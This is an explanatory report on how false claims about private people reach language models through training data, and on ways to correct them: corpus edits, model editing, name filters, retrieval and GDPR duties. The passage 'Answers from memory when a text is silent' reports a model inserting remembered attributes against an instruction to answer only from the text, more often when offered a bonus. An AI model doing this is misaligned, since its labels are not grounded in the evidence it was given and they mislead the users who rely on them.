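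Both audits studied filters for toxicity or quality, and neither checked whether the deleted sentences were true, so their percentages can't predict what a filter for false statements would remove. The percentages are also weak evidence about most private people, because the first audit counted only people with a Wikidata entry and the second looked at groups.

The way the filters fail does carry over. A word list flags a page for its subject, regardless of what the page says about it. A curator who tried to protect people by deleting pages with words such as "theft" and "convicted" would remove the false summary about Tarrowby, the newspaper's accurate report and any notice that a court had acquitted someone. Witnesses, victims and wrongly accused defendants would lose the largest number of true pages about them.

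The choice of filter matters as much as its strictness. In the first audit, only 35.8% of the sentences flagged by Dolma's toxicity classifier were also flagged by another widely used classifier. Two filters for false claims could similarly remove about the same amount of text but erase different people from the data, and a developer who reported only the total would not notice. A useful audit would count the people affected as well as the pages removed, and record how many people lost their last accurate page.

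## What models say about named people, and how errors get corrected

Auditors can question a trained model about real people with retrieval switched off. In these audits, models recall a good deal about famous people and much less about private ones. The audits seldom show which page an answer came from, which makes false answers hard to correct.

### Which facts a model has stored

In *What Should LLMs Forget?*, Staufer (2025) tested open models on 200 people from Wikidata, 100 with a large web presence and 100 with a small one. For each person, he took five kinds of fact (occupation, language, birthplace, sex and citizenship) and worded each fact in 11 ways. He then replaced the true value with each of 100 others and compared the probabilities each model assigned to the resulting sentences.

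Some values, such as a birthplace of London, are likely for anyone. Staufer's score allows for this by comparing the real name with scrambled versions of it, such as "Enaj Doe" for "Jane Doe". The negative log-likelihood, NLL, is higher the less likely the model finds a sentence. With Staufer's settings, the score for a name *h* and a value *v* simplifies to

*s*(*h*, *v*) = average NLL(scrambled names, *v*) − NLL(*h*, *v*).

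A high score means the real name makes the value more likely than similar-looking names do. A fact counted as stored only if the true value ranked first in all 11 phrasings.

| Model | Facts stored, well-known people | Facts stored, lesser-known people | Lesser-known people with no stored fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.8% | 22.4% | 3 of 100 |
| Mistral 7B | 29.0% | 13.5% | 23 of 100 |
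| Mistral Small 24B | 19.4% | 6.9% | 46 of 100 |

The result depends heavily on the counting rule. If one successful phrasing is enough, Llama 3.1 8B had stored over 80% of the facts about well-known people. Luck explains little of that figure, because chance alone would put the true value first at least once in 11 independent attempts only about 10% of the time. An employer who asks one question in one form faces a risk somewhere between the strict figure and the lenient one.

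Even the people in the lesser-known group have Wikidata entries, and Staufer leaves people without them to future work. Staufer and Morehouse (2026), in *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*, studied people more like Joan Tarrowby. They had 303 EU residents test GPT-4o on their own names, choosing from 50 features such as eye colour, employer and criminal convictions. Participants judged 45% of the model's top guesses correct.

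Accuracy varied widely around that average. GPT-4o gave the correct sex 94% of the time, but the correct occupation in only 2 of 30 cases and the correct date of birth 4% of the time. For a separate set of famous people, the birth dates it gave had a precision of at least 83%.

The test may also have revealed some answers. GPT-4o had to complete sentences that ended in either the first two letters of the participant's true answer or two random letters. The random pairs always included a vowel, so "bl" or "br" could come only from a true answer such as "blue" or "brown". This could explain part of the model's success with eye and hair colour, which the researchers considered hard to attribute to guessing the most common colour.

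The occupation result is more informative because GPT-4o nearly always failed even with the hint. Of the 30 people who tested their occupation, 25 said it could be found online. Some of those pages may never have reached the corpus, and the model may have been trained on others without retaining them. Either way, a page about a private person often has no effect that a simple question would reveal. The same is probably true of false pages, which would give Tarrowby some protection, but GPT-4o dates from 2024 and newer models may retain more.

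Neither audit measured how often models accuse people of things they did not do. Only three participants tested what models said about their criminal convictions, too few to support any conclusion. For *Personal Data Accuracy is a Blind Spot in LLM Privacy Research*, Magnussen and Böhme (2026) searched three incident databases, legal complaints and the research literature. They found very few documented cases of false statements about people and no benchmark dedicated to such statements.

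### Answers from memory when a text is silent

A stored fact can also affect a model's answers when it is supposed to rely on a text. Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, put the names of 995 people whose English Wikipedia biographies are among the most viewed into short descriptions of ordinary lives. Some descriptions contradicted the famous person's real attributes, for instance by making an actor a plumber in Winnipeg. Others gave no occupation, age or country. The models had to label these attributes from the text alone and answer "cannot determine" if the text gave no evidence.

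Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna recognised 93% to 99% of the famous names. When a description contradicted what a model had learned about the person in training, the model never gave the learned answer instead. When the description left out a detail, Claude and Gemini kept to the text, but GPT-5.6 Luna filled in the famous person's occupation 17.0% of the time, age bracket 14.9% and country 6.8%. It never filled in these details when the same texts used made-up names. Promising a bonus for specific answers raised the occupation figure to 29.3%.

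Of the labels that GPT-5.6 Luna supplied without evidence, 98.6% were true of the famous person, so a fact-checker would have approved them. A curator who uses a model to label what each person did on a page could therefore get labels that the page does not support. If the model had learned a false claim, it might attach that claim to a page that does not make it. Replacing names with a placeholder removed the effect completely, and so did reminding the model that the person might only share a name with someone famous.

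The study covered only very famous people, so it can't show whether a weakly stored claim about someone obscure, such as a bookkeeper, would intrude in the same way. The models also claimed to recognise a specific person 5% to 20% of the time when asked about names invented for the experiment, so auditors need such names for comparison.

These audits therefore reveal little about a model's training data. A correct birth date is strong evidence that the date was in the data, because a lucky guess is unlikely, but a model may correctly guess someone's sex or native language from the name alone. A false accusation could have any of the origins described earlier.

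### Correcting the pages

Suppose a new model with retrieval off calls Tarrowby a thief, and she sends its developer the newspaper's report of the trial. Suppose also that another Joan Tarrowby works as a vet in Ontario.

The developer could delete the false summary from the corpus or replace it with a corrected version. Either change would affect only models trained from scratch afterward, probably months later at best, and people could keep using the existing one. The developer would also have to find every copy and paraphrase. Deleting particular pages would not affect the vet, but deleting every page that contains the name would also remove pages about her.

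Corrections often fail to reach training data even when an official body publishes them in a structured form. In *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, Gracia (2026) searched a public legal dataset for known errors in European Union laws. Of the 2,082 errors he could test, 95.5% remained uncorrected. Another dataset contained about 12,200 retracted scientific papers and did not mention the retraction for 79% of them. An AI model did almost all the reading and classifying, and a law student checked only some examples, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain.

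Copies of an error on other sites make it harder to correct. Gracia found at least 124 of the corrected legal errors repeated in web corpora, 113 of them on sites not run by the EU. A local newspaper's corrections are probably less effective, because no official register records them.

Training a model on a page that contains an error does not necessarily make the model repeat it. Gracia compared a model trained on legal texts, including this dataset, with its base model. The legal model preferred the erroneous wording in 53.0% of pairs and the base model in 54.6%, so the extra training had not measurably increased the preference for errors. Tarrowby should still want the page corrected, but neither the error nor its correction is certain to affect the model.

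### Changing the trained model

Developers can instead try to alter the existing model. Binns and Edwards (2024), in *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era*, describe two methods. Knowledge editing finds the parts of the network that produce a particular fact and adjusts their values to make another answer more likely. Machine unlearning is meant to reverse the effect of chosen training documents without retraining the model from scratch.

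Editing suits Tarrowby's case better than unlearning, because it can make "witness" the likely answer. Magnussen and Böhme point out that unlearning deletes or suppresses information without supplying the correct version. The model could then generate a different falsehood about her.

Either method is much quicker than training a new model, but both can make the model worse at unrelated tasks, so the developer would need time to check for damage. Staufer also cites work in which researchers recovered supposedly removed information by training the model further or wording prompts carefully.

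An edit tied to the name "Joan Tarrowby" could make a model say that the vet was a witness at an English theft trial. Models already confuse people who share a name. Magnussen and Böhme list a case in which a model merged two American senators called Grundy into one man who served in both the 1830s and 1929–30. Adding a town or an occupation to the edit would reduce this risk, but the edit might then fail when a user gives only the name. The model might also still give its old answer when asked the reverse question, who stole from the swimming club.

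The number of correction requests could be another problem. Binns and Edwards report that researchers have edited tens of thousands of facts into one model. Google's search engine has received an average of 47,000 requests a month to remove links about people, according to a study that Staufer cites. If developers received a tenth as many, they would have about 56,000 a year, which is around the most edits anyone has tried.

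### Blocking the name

The quickest response to a false claim about someone is a filter that stops the chatbot from answering whenever that person's name appears. A developer could add one within hours. But the claim remains in the model, and a user who asks about "the bookkeeper in the swimming-club case" may still get it.

A name filter also removes everything true about the person. Microsoft blocked the name of Martin Bernklau, a German court reporter, after its Copilot chatbot described him as the perpetrator of crimes he had covered. Magnussen and Böhme observe that readers and possible employers may then be unable to find his work. A filter on Tarrowby's name would hide her Channel swim, along with information about the vet in Ontario, who had made no complaint.

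A narrower filter could block only the claim that Joan Tarrowby is a thief. A second model would have to compare each answer with a list of disputed claims, which takes more computation and will sometimes fail. The model could still answer questions about the vet, but if a third Joan Tarrowby really had been convicted of theft, the filter would block that fact too.

### Relying on a corrected page

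With retrieval on, a chatbot can answer from the newspaper's report as soon as the report is in its search index, perhaps within days. The experiments on silent texts suggest this can work well, since all three models answered from the text whenever it contradicted their memory.

They also suggest that a publisher should replace a false statement with the correct one, not just delete it. If the summary site only deletes the sentence about the theft, the page no longer states what Tarrowby did, and some models may fill the gap with what they learned in training. If the page states that she gave evidence for the prosecution, models can use that instead.

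Retrieval may still return the false summary alongside the true report. Gracia tested a similar conflict by showing five models the original and corrected wording of a law. Without labels, they chose the corrected version 53% of the time, which is close to chance. When both versions were dated and the correction was labelled, the four larger models chose it 99% to 100% of the time, and the smallest 65%. A search tool could provide such labels for Tarrowby if publishers marked their corrections clearly. However, the test was easy because the label nearly gave away the answer, and unrelated websites seldom label each other's mistakes.

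The vet is safe from this method only if the search tool can tell the two women apart. In the Aachen case, the false answer about a doctor described events involving a different former professor.

| Method | What changes | Likely delay | Likely effect on the vet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct or delete pages | The next model | Months or longer | None, unless the developer deletes by name |
| Edit the model | The current model | Days or weeks | May inherit the edited facts |
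| Block the name | The chatbot's answers | Hours or days | Disappears too |
| Retrieve a corrected page | Answers that use search | Days, once indexed | None, unless the tool confuses the two |

The delays are estimates, because developers rarely publish how long such requests take. A sensible developer would apply a narrow block at once, correct the search index, and record the false claim for whoever builds the next corpus.

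Checking that a correction worked requires repeating the prompt many times. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which individuals models name when they answer from web pages, found that a given name reappeared in a median of 5% of attempts when a prompt was repeated. If the theft claim appeared that rarely, ten clean answers would be almost no evidence of a correction, since an uncorrected model would produce them 60% of the time. Tarrowby would need 59 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the claim at least once.

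### What the law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires organisations to keep personal data accurate, correct it on request, and in some circumstances erase it. They normally have a month to respond to a request, and can extend that by two months. Britain kept its own version of the law, so Tarrowby could rely on similar rights.

Lawyers disagree about whether these rights apply to the trained model. The Hamburg data protection authority's *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) argues that merely storing a language model does not count as processing personal data. Its main reasons are that the model holds fragments of words instead of sentences about people, that training turns personal data into abstract numbers, and that the links between fragments reflect patterns of language, not information about an individual.

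Binns and Edwards reject all three arguments. Some names are single tokens, and a model represents a name differently depending on the surrounding words, which often identify one person. Encrypted files are also unreadable numbers, yet the law treats them as personal data if the holder has the key. The pattern linking "2008 US Presidential Election winner" to "Obama" is both a pattern of language and a fact about a man. They concede that Hamburg may be right about people with no online presence, because a model can only generalise about them from similar names.

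The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, took a middle position in December 2024. It wrote that models trained on personal data "cannot, in all cases, be considered anonymous" (quoted in Staufer). Developers must assess whether someone could extract personal data by means reasonably likely to be used. In July 2025 Germany's federal data protection commissioner, the BfDI (2025), opened a consultation on the subject and warned that models can reproduce personal information from their training data word for word.

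The audits fit this case-by-case approach better than a single rule for all models. GPT-4o reliably gave famous people's birth dates, which it was unlikely to get right by chance, but it rarely gave a private person's occupation correctly. A model might therefore hold personal data about a senator but none about Tarrowby.

The dispute matters more when someone wants the model itself changed than when they object to what a chatbot tells its users. Even on Hamburg's view, people can ask for a system's outputs to be corrected or deleted (Digital Policy Alert, *Published HmbBfDI position on nexus between the General Data Protection Regulation*). But if the model holds no personal data, a developer can argue that blocking the output is enough.

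Staufer and Morehouse propose that rights should apply to statements a model makes consistently about a person, true or false, but not to guesses that vary between attempts. This is practical because a random guess contains nothing stable to correct. But a chatbot that accused Tarrowby of theft on Monday and fraud on Tuesday would harm her as much as one that repeated the same accusation, and she might have no right to a correction under this rule.

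Binns and Edwards consider it uncontroversial that text scraped from the web contains personal data, so the duty of accuracy can apply to a training corpus whatever a court decides about the model. Nobody has yet settled what that duty requires of curators who collect billions of pages and can't check them.

Recent rulings have done little to clarify what accuracy requires of a chatbot. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, report that a court in Rome annulled the Italian privacy authority's fine against OpenAI on 18 March 2026. The court ruled purely on grounds of jurisdiction and did not decide the accuracy question. They also cite a task force of the European board, which concluded that technical difficulty does not excuse a developer from the duty of accuracy. It is still unclear whether a name filter satisfies that duty.

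### Who decides what is true about a person

Usually nobody decides whether a statement about a private person is true before it enters a training corpus. Publishers choose what to print, what to correct and whether to allow crawlers, and developers choose the filters. The truth of a particular claim comes up only when someone complains. The developer then decides first, usually without access to court records or local knowledge, and a regulator or judge may overrule the developer.

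Tarrowby can seldom find out what a developer has collected about her, because few developers release their training data. OpenAI has said that it filters out sites that aggregate personal information. Binns and Edwards call this description unclear and suspect that the filtering leaves in news sites, Wikipedia and books. When they and colleagues reviewed model providers' terms in March 2023, very few mentioned data protection. A year later most did, but the remedies they offered were still sketchy.

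A public search tool for closed corpora would let people find false claims before a model repeats them. It would also help a stalker collect everything a developer has stored about someone. Google already asks people to prove their identity before it considers removing links about them, and developers could require the same proof before showing someone the pages that contain their name. Even then, the tool would have to separate Tarrowby's pages from the vet's.
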